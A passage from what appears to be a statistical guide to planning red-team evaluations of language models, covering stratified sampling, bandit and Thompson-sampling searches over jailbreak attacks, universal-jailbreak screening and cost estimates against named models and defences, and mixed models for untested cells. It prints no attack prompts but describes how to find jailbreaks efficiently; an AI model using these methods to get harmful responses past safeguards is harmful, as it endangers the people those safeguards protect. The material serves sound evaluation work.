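| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
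| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, the same strata with proportional allocation cut the error by 8.6%, and the full method cut it by 16.3%. Allocation based on the target's true standard deviations would have cut it by only 17.2%, so better estimates of those deviations would hardly have helped. Any large improvement would have to come from better strata.

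The 0.75 in the formula also keeps the allocation close to proportional. Since √[c(1 − c)] is at most 0.5, no stratum can be sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another, apart from rounding. Part of the method's advantage over LURE may therefore come from its milder weights rather than from the strata.

### What carries over to attacks

All these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and the evidence from safety data is mixed. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared random sampling with four weighted versions of active testing for Gemini 2.5 Flash, using labels for 1% of the items. The model rated content for safety and was not itself attacked. On ToxicChat, a set of conversations with chatbots, the best version had an average error of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for random sampling. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments, all four versions did worse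 than random sampling, with average errors of 8.8 to 12.0 points compared with 5.3. Each average comes from only five runs.

The closest test on attack data is in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* by Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025). They sent GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each with an instruction to begin the response by agreeing. They wanted to count the requests that the model refuses more than a given share of the time. Their method keeps a distribution of plausible refusal rates for each request and next sends the request that should most reduce the uncertainty about the count.

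With a threshold of 95%, this method did no better than giving every request the same number of calls, because most requests had refusal rates above 95% and confirming that takes many calls for each one. With thresholds of 80% or less, a few calls settled most requests, and the method saved 54% to 84% of the budget. It estimates a count from a Bayesian model rather than a weighted average, so these results do not show how well LURE would work on attacks. But they suggest that adaptive allocation helps only if a minority of the items are still in doubt.

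Stratified estimates remain unbiased for attacks, because unbiasedness depends only on how the evaluator draws the sample. The savings may not carry over, however. A small model's uncertainty about a science question predicts reasonably well whether a larger model will answer it correctly, but its response to an attack may be a poor predictor of another model's, as the reversal between Mousetrap and MML showed. Ten surrogate responses per item in the running example would also add up to 2.16 million. Some attacks revise their prompt after each response from the target, so there is no finished prompt to give the surrogate in advance.

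The evaluator in the running example can probably manage without a surrogate, because attacks make natural strata and 60 first-stage calls per attack are enough to separate rates of 1% and 30%. She should also use a much smaller offset than 0.75, the value Liu and colleagues tuned on a benchmark. In the example with two strata, an offset of 0.75 would give the small stratum 22% of the calls instead of 48% and cut the variance by 19% instead of 41%.

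### A minimum for every stratum

An allocation that is best for estimating the average can leave too few calls for the cells that matter most. Suppose 20 of the 1,800 low-rate cells could produce exceptionally dangerous responses, and the evaluator expects a 0.1% success rate in those 20. Neyman allocation would give them, as a separate stratum, about 37 of the 20,000 calls, or fewer than two per cell. If all 37 attempts failed, the true rate could still be as high as 7.8%.

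She can prevent this by setting a minimum number of calls for each stratum before dividing the rest. Liu and colleagues' minimum of one label keeps the average unbiased, but she needs at least two results to estimate a stratum's variance and far more to estimate its rate. If she set a minimum of 299 calls for the 20 dangerous cells and every attempt failed, she could rule out an average rate of 1% or more among them. This would move 262 calls from the other strata and raise the variance of the overall average by only about 1.3%.

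Comparing models also requires a minimum number of calls to each one. If the 360 cells at 30% all belonged to one weak model, Neyman allocation would give that model 9,589 calls and each of the others about 2,080, whereas an even spread would give each model 3,333. The overall average would be more precise, but the five stronger models would be harder to tell apart. Adaptive allocation can still help a comparison if it chooses the requests jointly for both models. In a simulation by Kher and colleagues, this approach identified the better of two systems in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for an even spread.

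A minimum number of calls for a stratum still guards only against a high average rate across its cells. Ruling out a 1% rate in each of the 20 dangerous cells separately would take 299 × 20 = 5,980 calls, about 30% of the budget. If she needs that guarantee, she should set those calls aside before allocating the rest.

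## Searching adaptively for failures

An evaluator can reserve calls for 20 dangerous cells only if she knows which cells are dangerous, and often she doesn't. If she mainly wants to find failures, she can use early results to choose where later calls go, dropping attacks the model keeps resisting and giving more calls to those that work. She will usually find more failures this way with the same number of calls.

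### Bandits and Thompson sampling

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts. He has to divide his coins between exploring machines he knows little about and exploiting the one that has paid best so far. His regret is how much less he wins, on average, than if he had always played the best machine. In red teaming, each attack is an arm and each success is a payout.

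*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo et al., 2025) used two simple rules to choose among ten attack styles. The epsilon-greedy rule picks the best style so far 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each style's measured success rate and picks the style with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a style gets more tries.

Thompson sampling instead keeps a distribution of plausible success rates for each attack. If the evaluator starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the distribution after s successes and f failures is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), with a mean of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Before each call, she draws a random rate from each attack's distribution and runs the attack with the highest draw. Suppose she has three attacks, A, B and C, which all start at Beta(1, 1).

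| Call | Draws for A, B and C | Attack run | Result | Updated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62, 0.35, 0.48 | A | Failure | A: Beta(1, 2), mean 33% |
| 2 | 0.21, 0.57, 0.44 | B | Success | B: Beta(2, 1), mean 67% |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.71, 0.55 | B | Failure | B: Beta(2, 2), mean 50% |

For the fourth call, C has a 43% chance of the highest draw, B has 40% and A has 17%. C leads because she has not tried it yet, and its distribution, which is still flat, often gives high draws. After hundreds of calls the distributions are narrow, and the best attack gives the highest draw nearly every time.

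In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried each of 12 risk categories once, then used Thompson sampling to choose among them. This kind of search tends to repeat a successful prompt with small changes, so they also required each new prompt to differ from recent ones in features such as role, language or format. The search found more failures than a fixed list of prompts on every target where they compared the two.

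The gain from a bandit depends on how much the attacks differ. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) compared four rules for choosing among seven types of attack on a small Llama model. After 200 conversations divided evenly among the attacks, each rule chose the attacks for 200 more. Even division succeeded in 78% of these, and the three adaptive rules in 84% or 85%, a gap small enough to be chance. Thompson sampling gave 121 of its 200 conversations to one attack and none to two others. One of those two had an 89% success rate under even division, so Thompson sampling had probably dropped a good attack after some unlucky failures. UCB gave no attack more than 57 conversations.

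*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on 70 attacks and 15 open models and found a much larger gain, with Thompson sampling beating random choice by about 37 percentage points. On one OpenAI model, Thompson sampling reached 49%, while an attack that was among the best on average reached only 6%.

A simpler alternative is to try every attack on a small pilot set of requests and keep the winner. Shukla and colleagues looked for an order of requests that would make the pilot misleading, and found one for which the winner later succeeded only 5.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for Thompson sampling. With the same number of calls, the pilot would test each attack on 129 requests, and a random sample of that size would rarely make such a weak attack look best. An evaluator who shuffles her requests can therefore use the simpler method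 without much risk.

### When past success rates go stale

Evaluators often have attack success rates from earlier tests. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) measured how useful these rates are for choosing among 30 attacks. For each of 100 harmful requests, a scheduler ordered the attacks, and the researchers ran up to five, stopping at the first success. They tested three models, and also tested one of them, GPT-5.2, with three defences: Backtranslation, which tries to reconstruct the intent behind a prompt; SmoothLLM, which checks whether responses stay consistent when the prompt changes slightly; and LlamaGuard, which uses a separate model to detect harmful content.

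The study compared four ways to order the attacks:

- by past success rate, measured on 50 other requests
- by a ranking that GPT-4o wrote for each request, based on the past rates and on descriptions of the attacks and the target
- by Thompson sampling, starting from the past rates and updating after each request
- by GPT-4o's ranking, adjusted for the successes and failures on earlier requests

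Thompson sampling gave each attack's past success rate the weight of five attempts. An attack with a past rate of 80% started at Beta(5, 2), which has a mean of 71%, and three failures would lower the mean to 50%. In the table, the first figure is the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded, and the second is the share for which at least one of up to five attacks succeeded.

| Target | Past rates | Model-written ranking | Thompson sampling | Ranking with feedback |
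|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92%, 99% | 92%, 99% | 86%, 99% | 92%, 99% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59%, 90% | 59%, 90% | 50%, 87% | 55%, 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36%, 77% | 39%, 79% | 43%, 78% | 44%, 80% |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12%, 62% | 31%, 67% | 25%, 62% | 39%, 67% |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27%, 51% | 27%, 54% | 26%, 55% | 28%, 55% |
| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3%, 19% | 5%, 28% | 5%, 25% | 14%, 35% |

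Without a defence, choosing attacks by their past success rates was hard to improve on. Thompson sampling did worse on the first attempt against DeepSeek and Gemma, because its random draws sometimes put a weaker attack first. Ziakas and colleagues also found that exploring lowered success on the first attempt. On GPT-4o, their UCB rule succeeded on 30% of requests with one attempt and 93% with ten, while a rival method that did not explore succeeded on 48% and 82%. They counted successes by keyword matching, which probably inflated all four figures.

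Past success rates were a poor guide once LlamaGuard was in place. The attack with the best past record fell out of the top ten, the one ranked seventh rose to first, and success within five attempts dropped from 77% to 19%. Much of that drop came from LlamaGuard blocking attacks regardless of their order. But ranking with feedback reached 35% against the same defence, so at least 16 of the 58 percentage points came from trying the wrong attacks first. Testing a protected model with an old ranking could therefore make the protection look better than it is.

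Feedback also helps when there are no past success rates. On GPT-5.2, a random order succeeded within five attempts on 19% of requests, GPT-4o's ranking on 55%, and Thompson sampling on 64%. Small differences in these results mean little, since each percentage point is one request. Thompson sampling's success rate within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 points depending on the order of the requests.

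Ranking the attacks required no calls to the target, but it used about 11,900 tokens per request on GPT-5.2, more than three times as many as the attacks themselves. About 90% of the ranking tokens came from a cache. Because testing stops at the first success, the evaluator learns which requests she can break, after an average of about 2.5 attempts on GPT-5.2, but very little about the attacks ranked near the bottom.

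### Learning about combinations nobody has tried

A plain bandit learns about each arm separately. If every cell in the running example were an arm, the evaluator would need 2,160 calls to try each one once. A contextual bandit instead describes each cell by its features and predicts success from those. If a cipher works in Bengali, the predicted chance of success also rises for similar ciphers in Bengali, including any she has never run.

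*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, published in April 2026, applied this to its 8 trillion combinations of requests and tactics. Before each attempt, the program picked 500 combinations at random and converted each into numbers that represent its meaning. A small neural network used these numbers to estimate each combination's success rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. The program then drew a score from each estimate, as in Thompson sampling, and used the highest-scoring combination to instruct an attacker model. After the attempt, it updated the network with the result.

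The researchers ran a "subtle" version, which explores more, and an "aggressive" one, which exploits more. The table compares both with random choice over 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B.

| | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity of those requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

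The aggressive version had five times as many successes as random choice but succeeded with only 22% more distinct requests. It used each successful request about four times on average, with different tactics. The subtle version had about a third as many successes as the aggressive one but succeeded with more distinct requests, which were nearly as varied as the random ones. The aggressive version is better for a developer who wants many examples of a known weakness to train against, while the subtle one is better for finding out how many kinds of request can get through.

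The network's training on one model partly carried over to another. After training on the smaller Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25% of attempts against Llama-3-70B without further training, compared with 9% for random choice and 45% after training on Llama itself.

Contextual bandits do not always beat plain ones. In one of Shukla and colleagues' experiments, which tested attacks on subject areas left out of training, plain Thompson sampling averaged 85%, compared with 47%, 54% and 70% for three contextual methods. Shukla and colleagues were not sure why. One likely reason is that they had about 129 training requests for each of their 70 attacks, enough to judge each attack directly. With 8 trillion combinations, almost none can be tried twice, so a search has to generalise. The representation also matters, since the network in the April study learned faster when its input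 placed texts with similar meanings close together.

The running example is closer to the first case. Plain Thompson sampling over the 180 attack-model pairs would average about 100 calls per pair. It would miss interactions with language, which a contextual bandit might find if the features describe the languages well.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published the *AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026. Its library contains 67 attack components: 23 cores that carry the request, 21 optional additions, 17 ways to transform the text or turn it into an image, and 6 follow-up messages. These combine into more than 100 million valid variants. The researchers ran 1,000 variants assembled at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer composed by hand, with both sets spread about evenly over the 23 cores.

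They looked for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning variants that succeed on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

| Model | 1,000 random variants | 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert did not tailor the variants to any model, yet 77% of them were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The two sets had high success rates in much the same domains on Grok and Gemini (a correlation of 0.93), so the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had also found. The researchers still needed the random set to estimate how much each component helped, because its components varied independently. The expert used a few strong components nearly everywhere, which makes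 their separate effects hard to estimate.

Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests would have required 540,000 attempts per model. The researchers screened the variants in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They ran every variant on 8 requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least 4. This took 60,000 attempts per model.
2. They ran the survivors on 24 new requests and again required a success rate of at least 50%.
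3. They ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests in the domain and required at least 75%, or 54 successes.

Because the first stage has a low threshold, it rarely rejects a good variant by chance. If attempts are independent, a variant with a 75% success rate has a 97% chance of passing, while one with a 20% rate has a 6% chance.

Judging errors are a bigger concern. On a sample of 600 labelled responses, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the true successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those rates applied to every variant, a variant would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured 75%. In biology, where the judges missed a third of the successes, no variant could reach 75%. The error rates must vary between variants, because an older model, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. But the counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low,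 and finding none in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini is weak evidence of safety there.

### What a jailbreak costs, and what a zero means

Dividing the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found gives about $58 each for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one, however, so FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding the first:

cost ≈ price per attempt × variants tried before one works × attempts per variant

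The estimate assumes that the attacker screens each variant on 8 requests and confirms the survivors on 103, which is enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one with 80% power. The estimated cost is higher when working variants are near-duplicates, because ten variants of one idea give the attacker fewer separate chances than ten different ideas. Outside biology, the estimates run from $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay roughly 5 to 11 times as much.

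When nobody finds a universal jailbreak, the formula divides by zero, so FAR.AI assumes three successes, because a search that should find three on average has only a 5% chance of finding none. This gives a lower bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for the other two models in biology. Because the two unbroken models have the same bound, readers cannot use it to tell which is more robust.

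The bound covers only attackers who draw variants from this library. Even if none of 1,000 random variants is universal, up to 0.3% of the library could be, which would be 300,000 out of 100 million variants. The library also leaves out attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target, such as TAP, which succeeded in 5% of attempts on Fable 5 in Franco's tests. That is far from a universal jailbreak, but it shows that the model can give harmful responses despite the zeros on the leaderboard.

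What we can conclude from an unsuccessful search also depends on how often the same search finds failures in other models. Kaur gives the example of a search that finds failures in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one (90% against 10%). If the search also reported failures in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would be only 1.5 times as likely (15% against 10%). Measuring how often the search finds failures in unsafe models requires a model known to be unsafe. Grok and Gemini partly serve that purpose, since the same 1,500 variants broke both hundreds of times.

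### The winner's curse

The highest of many measured success rates tends to overstate the true rate, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose 30 attacks all have a true success rate of 10%, and the evaluator tries each one 20 times. On average, the most successful attack will succeed about five times, a measured rate of 25%.

The leaderboard's threshold has a mild version of this problem. A variant with a true success rate of 70% has about a one-in-five chance of at least 54 successes in 72 attempts, and every variant could pass in any of five domains. The final 72 requests also included the 32 used in the first two stages, so not all of the evidence was new.

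An adaptive search can also underestimate an attack's success rate. If the attack fails its first few attempts by bad luck, the search drops it and makes no further calls that could correct the estimate.

The overall success rate of a search is even less informative about the model. In the earlier sampling example, with five attacks at 30% and 25 at 1%, the true average is 5.8%, but a search that used all its calls on the five strong attacks would succeed 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that *CART*'s results are not estimates of how often failures occur in deployment.

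Judging errors add to the problem, because a search guided by the judge's verdicts will also move towards prompts whose responses the judge wrongly marks as failures. This happened with Best-of-N, which kept responses that were false alarms.

### Retests, random calls and recorded probabilities

The simplest remedy is to retest the apparent successes with new requests and new seeds and report only the retest results. In the example with 30 equal attacks, 100 new attempts with the winning attack would succeed about 10% of the time. A different judge or a person should score the retests, since the original judge would probably repeat its false alarms. The evaluator should also retest a few attacks that the search dropped early.

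Retests correct the rates of individual attacks but don't give an average for the whole grid. To estimate that average, the evaluator needs to make some of her calls at random throughout the search. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) sets out the method for experiments on the inner workings of models, and it also applies to a red-team grid. Before each call, the evaluator sets and records the probability of choosing each combination. As in active testing, she then weights each result by its probability under random testing divided by its probability under the actual search, which corrects for its chance of selection. Keeping 20% of the calls random caps the weights at 5.

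Suppose she makes 15,000 calls, of which 20% are random and 80% go to the five strong attacks. The strong attacks then get 83.3% of the calls instead of the 16.7% they would get under random testing, so each of their results has a weight of 0.2. Results from the other 25 attacks have a weight of 5.

| | Entirely random | 20% random, 80% on strong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 875 | 3,775 |
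| Unweighted success rate | 5.8% | 25.2% |
| Weighted success rate | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Standard error of the weighted rate | 0.19 points | 0.18 points |

The search finds more than four times as many failures and estimates the average just as precisely. If she had recorded which calls were random but not the probabilities, she could still have averaged the 3,000 random results, with a standard error of 0.43 points. She can also check the weighted average as she goes if she uses a confidence sequence designed for such weights.

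Thompson sampling does not give its selection probabilities directly, but she can estimate them by repeating the draws thousands of times before each call. In the earlier example with three attacks, she would record 17%, 40% and 43% before the fourth call. Apart from ties, the UCB rule is deterministic, so every arm it does not pick has a probability of zero. She can weight its results only if she mixes in random calls. If an attacker model writes new prompts during the search, there is no fixed list of prompts to average over, so she can estimate a rate only from the random calls on the original grid.

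*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar approach to models that rarely make mistakes, repeatedly shifting the sampling towards regions where failures have occurred. But as *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out, weighting cannot recover a kind of failure that the search never produced. In the example, 3,000 random calls over 2,160 cells would leave about a quarter of the cells untested.

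After the pilot, the evaluator has 18,560 calls left. She could randomly split her 100 requests in half and use the first half for a search of 15,000 calls, with 3,000 of them chosen at random. The remaining calls are enough to retest 35 cells on the 50 requests the search did not use, with two seeds per request.

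## Estimating the cells that were not run

The balanced plan covers 360 of the 2,160 cells and leaves 1,800 without results. The evaluator can still estimate their success rates from the cells she ran. A mixed model does this by adding up the effects of the attack, the model, the language and their pairings. Matrix completion assumes that a few hidden traits explain most of the table. Both methods can also reduce noise in the estimates for cells that had only a few calls.

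### A mixed model of the grid

The logistic regression described earlier adds up the average effects of attack, model and language. A mixed model can include the pairs as well:

log(odds of success) = baseline + attack + model + language + attack-by-model + attack-by-language + model-by-language

For one untested cell, the sum might be −3.0 + 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = −2.2, which corresponds to a success rate of 10%.

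The running example has 48 levels and 612 pairs, so the evaluator has to estimate 660 effects from 360 cells. Ordinary regression can't do this, but a mixed model can. It assumes that the effects of each kind follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates the width of each curve from the data. If attack-by-language effects are usually small, for example, the estimate for any one of them stays near zero unless the evidence for a large effect is strong.

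The result is partial pooling, in which each cell's estimate is a compromise between its own results and those of similar cells. Suppose a cell has no successes in nine runs, while similar cells suggest a rate of 10%. The program makes the compromise on the log-odds scale, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if the prediction counts as a number of earlier runs:

weight of the prediction = p(1 − p)/s² − 1

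Here p is the predicted rate and s is the typical error of such predictions. In the ten-language study, predictions made by adding up the average effects had a typical error of about 18 percentage points, and knowing every pairwise effect exactly would have cut it to about 10. With p and s both at 0.1, the prediction counts as much as 0.09/0.01 − 1 = 8 runs. Combining it with nine actual runs at a rate of 0% gives an estimate for the cell of (8 × 10% + 9 × 0%)/17 = 4.7%. In the table, the weight stays at eight runs and the prediction varies.

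| The cell's own results | Prediction of 1% | Prediction of 10% | Prediction of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not run | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 0 successes in 9 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 19% |
| 0 successes in 55 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 5.1% |

Nine failures therefore lead to a different estimated success rate for an attack that works nearly everywhere else than for one that has never worked. The estimate of 4.7% is still uncertain, with about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 15%. Without data from the other cells, the nine failures would rule out only rates above 28%.

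A mixed model cannot learn the effect of a pair that the evaluator never ran. If attack 7 has not run on model 5 in any language, the estimated effect of that pair stays at zero. The balanced plan runs every pair at least once, but its aliasing remains. If attack 7 does surprisingly well in language 4 on model 5, the regression divides the unexpected part of the result among the three pairs, mostly according to how much effects of each kind usually vary.

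*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) warns that the assumed curves can produce estimates even where the data cannot separate the effects. If the evaluator ran half of the attacks only on models 1 to 3 and the other half only on models 4 to 6, the program would still print a comparison between the two groups of models, based only on the assumptions.

### Similar questions and small samples

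*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, argues for using mixed models on ordinary benchmarks. It analyses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of a similar kind. Two language models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, just as a claim about requests in general is less certain than one about the evaluator's own 100 requests.

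For generalized accuracy, the mixed models gave about the same estimates as plain averages, with narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, which the evaluator can partly check against the data. The mixed models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, a set of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks. They tended to get the same questions right or wrong each time on word problems about tables, but were less consistent on logical fallacies. A red-teamer could use the same analysis to find out whether a 10% success rate comes from a few requests that nearly always work or from many that occasionally do.

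The UK AI Security Institute developed a Bayesian version, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), for evaluations that may have fewer than 20 data points each. A common rule of thumb for t-tests is at least 20 to 30 per group. The *HiBayES* models nest repeated attempts within questions and questions within subject areas, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another.

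A shorter account, UK AISI's *HiBayES*, describes a test on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, in which models solved some tasks every time and others never. A regression that let success rates vary between tasks fitted these results better than one that did not. Harmful requests can also split this way, so the evaluator should check for it before she trusts the intervals. She also has to choose a prior for each group of effects, which can matter with so few data points. The institute tested the method on public capability benchmarks, so its results don't show how well the bell curves describe attacks.

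### When more requests do not help

Mixed models can also show which kind of extra run would be most useful. Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine agent benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds (the software through which a model acts). Many combinations were missing. They wanted to know how reliably such results rank models, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). For a single benchmark, the formula is:

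reliability = M / [M + (task-by-model)/t + (scaffold-by-model)/s + remainder/(t × s)]

M is the variance between models, and the other names stand for the variances of the interactions. There are t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that are divided by t. If the scaffold-by-model variance is twice M and there are two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 2/2) = 0.5, however many tasks the evaluator adds. With eight scaffolds, the limit is 0.8.

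On the real benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. An unlimited number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On one web-browsing benchmark, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Most benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the estimates of how much scaffolds matter are rough.

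In a red-team grid, attacks correspond to scaffolds and requests to tasks. If the evaluator ranks six models with four attacks, she will learn very little about how they would rank under other attacks by adding a thousand more requests.

### Matrix completion

In a table with models as rows and tests as columns, the simplest kind of matrix completion assumes a single hidden trait, which makes every row a multiple of every other. If model 1 scores 40% and 20% on two tests and model 2 scores 10% on the second, model 2 should score 20% on the first. With two traits, models can also have different strengths. The number of traits is the table's rank. Unlike the mixed model above, matrix completion can predict an interaction for a model-test pair that nobody has run, because it assumes that interactions follow a pattern.

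Zeng and Papailiopoulos, in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (June 2026), collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the cells had a score. They put the scores on the log-odds scale, subtracted the averages for each model and benchmark, and used two traits to explain what was left. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points.

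With results from five well-chosen benchmarks for each model, the median prediction error was 3.93 points. This figure makes the predictions look more accurate than they were, because it counts the five known scores as perfect predictions and the researchers chose the benchmarks using the same table. The median also doesn't measure the worst errors, and the typical error varied about 40-fold between models. Predictions were unreliable for models that did not resemble any other model in the table.

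Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues used matrix completion to estimate averages in *CollabEval* (July 2026). They filled in tables of models and individual prompts for five datasets, including an 825 × 998 table of translation scores. They then corrected the average prediction for bias, much as Wu and colleagues did, using a random sample of prompts that the model had run.

Confidence intervals were up to about 30% narrower than with ordinary sampling, and 45% of the results gave about the same precision as 60% did with ordinary sampling. Treating the predictions as real results, with no correction, produced intervals that missed the true average too often. The method needs neither a response nor a judgment for the cells it skips, so it would save calls to the target model. Its guarantee covers each model's average and the differences between averages, but not individual cells.

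Both studies had dozens of models or more in most of their tables, while the running example has six. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) tested smaller groups. It combined matrix completion with a comparison of what models wrote in response to similar questions, even if no two models had answered the same one. It used two tables, one with 93 models and 18 tasks and the other with 45 models and 16 tasks. The figures below are average errors in percentage points for cells with no results.

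| Models and share of cells run | 18 tasks: scores only | 18 tasks: with responses | 16 tasks: scores only | 16 tasks: with responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, half of cells | 10.5 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Ten models, half of cells | 13.9 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| Ten models, a fifth of cells | 20.8 | 17.2 | 14.4 | 10.8 |

The last row is closest to the running example, where the balanced plan runs a sixth of the cells. With errors of 11 to 17 points, the estimates can separate an attack that usually works from one that rarely does, but they can't distinguish a 1% success rate from a 5% one.

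### Scores missing by choice

The usual guarantees for matrix completion assume that cells are missing at random, which isn't true of public scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues add that whether a score exists depends on the developer, the release date and how well people expect the model to do, although their own tests removed cells at random.

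Red-team results are often missing for similar reasons. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of attempts in the cells where the evaluator expected trouble and on 2% in the others. If she runs only the first group, either method will predict far too high a rate for the second. Predicting too low a rate is more dangerous. If a developer publishes only the tests its model passed, the completed table will make the model look safer than it is. Hiding some published scores and predicting them would not expose the problem, because the hidden scores went through the same selection.

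Choosing cells based on recorded results does less harm. If a search dropped an attack after several failures, those failures are still in the data, and a correctly specified mixed model can allow for them. The model cannot allow for a choice based on something nobody recorded, such as an expert's hunch. An evaluator who plans to predict the missing cells should therefore pick at least some cells at random.

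### Does this work for attacks?

Capability scores are unusually easy to predict, since a model that does well on one exam usually does well on others. The nearest equivalent for attacks is *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, in which Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent each of 79 models 2,622 prompts taken from the last turns of multi-turn attacks. They grouped models that gave similar responses, then predicted the average success rate of attacks on a new model from similar models and from its own results on a few prompts.

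With five prompts, the average error was 10.8 percentage points. When the researchers tried to identify the most vulnerable quarter of the models, they scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would get about 0.25. Compared with simply averaging a model's own results, using information from other models cut the error by about 5 points with five prompts but by only 0.3 points with 50. In the running example, each model gets about 3,000 calls, so the method would add almost nothing to the estimate of each model's average. It would be more useful to a company that has to screen hundreds of versions of a model.

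The study predicted average success rates, which are little help in predicting which attack will work. Responses to harmless prompts predicted these averages about as well as responses to a typical category of harmful prompts. Helm, Liu and Yang take this as a sign that the method captures a model's general behaviour rather than its specific weaknesses.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied whether particular attack prompts carry over from one model to another. They applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each from 20 open models. They measured how similar two models were by running 10,000 harmless instructions through both and checking whether these produced similar internal activity. Among the 380 pairings, a prompt's strength on one model was never a poor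 guide to its success on a very similar model, but for less similar models it was sometimes a poor guide and sometimes a good one.

An attack that works on one model is therefore worth trying on similar models, but a lack of similarity is no reason to skip a test. Like the coverage measures based on internal activity, this similarity measure works only for open models. Neither study predicted results for untested combinations of attack, model and language.

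### Unusual cells

Safety testing is meant to find unusual cells, but both methods pull the estimates for those cells towards the average. Suppose an attack succeeds five times in nine on a cell where similar cells suggest a rate of 1%. With the weight of eight runs used above, partial pooling reduces the measured 56% to 30%. If the evaluator had not run the cell, her estimate would have stayed at 1%. Matrix completion has the same weakness because it treats a failure that fits none of the few hidden traits as noise.

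Average accuracy can hide this completely. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a measure of how far an average falls short of the worst case:

(best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

This measure is 0 if every variant of an attack does equally well and close to 1 if only a few work. Computed across cells instead of variants, it would be 0.99 for the earlier example of a model that fails on 60% of attempts in three cells and on 0.1% in the other 357. A method that predicted 0.1% everywhere would be almost exactly right in those 357 cells but far too low in the three that matter.

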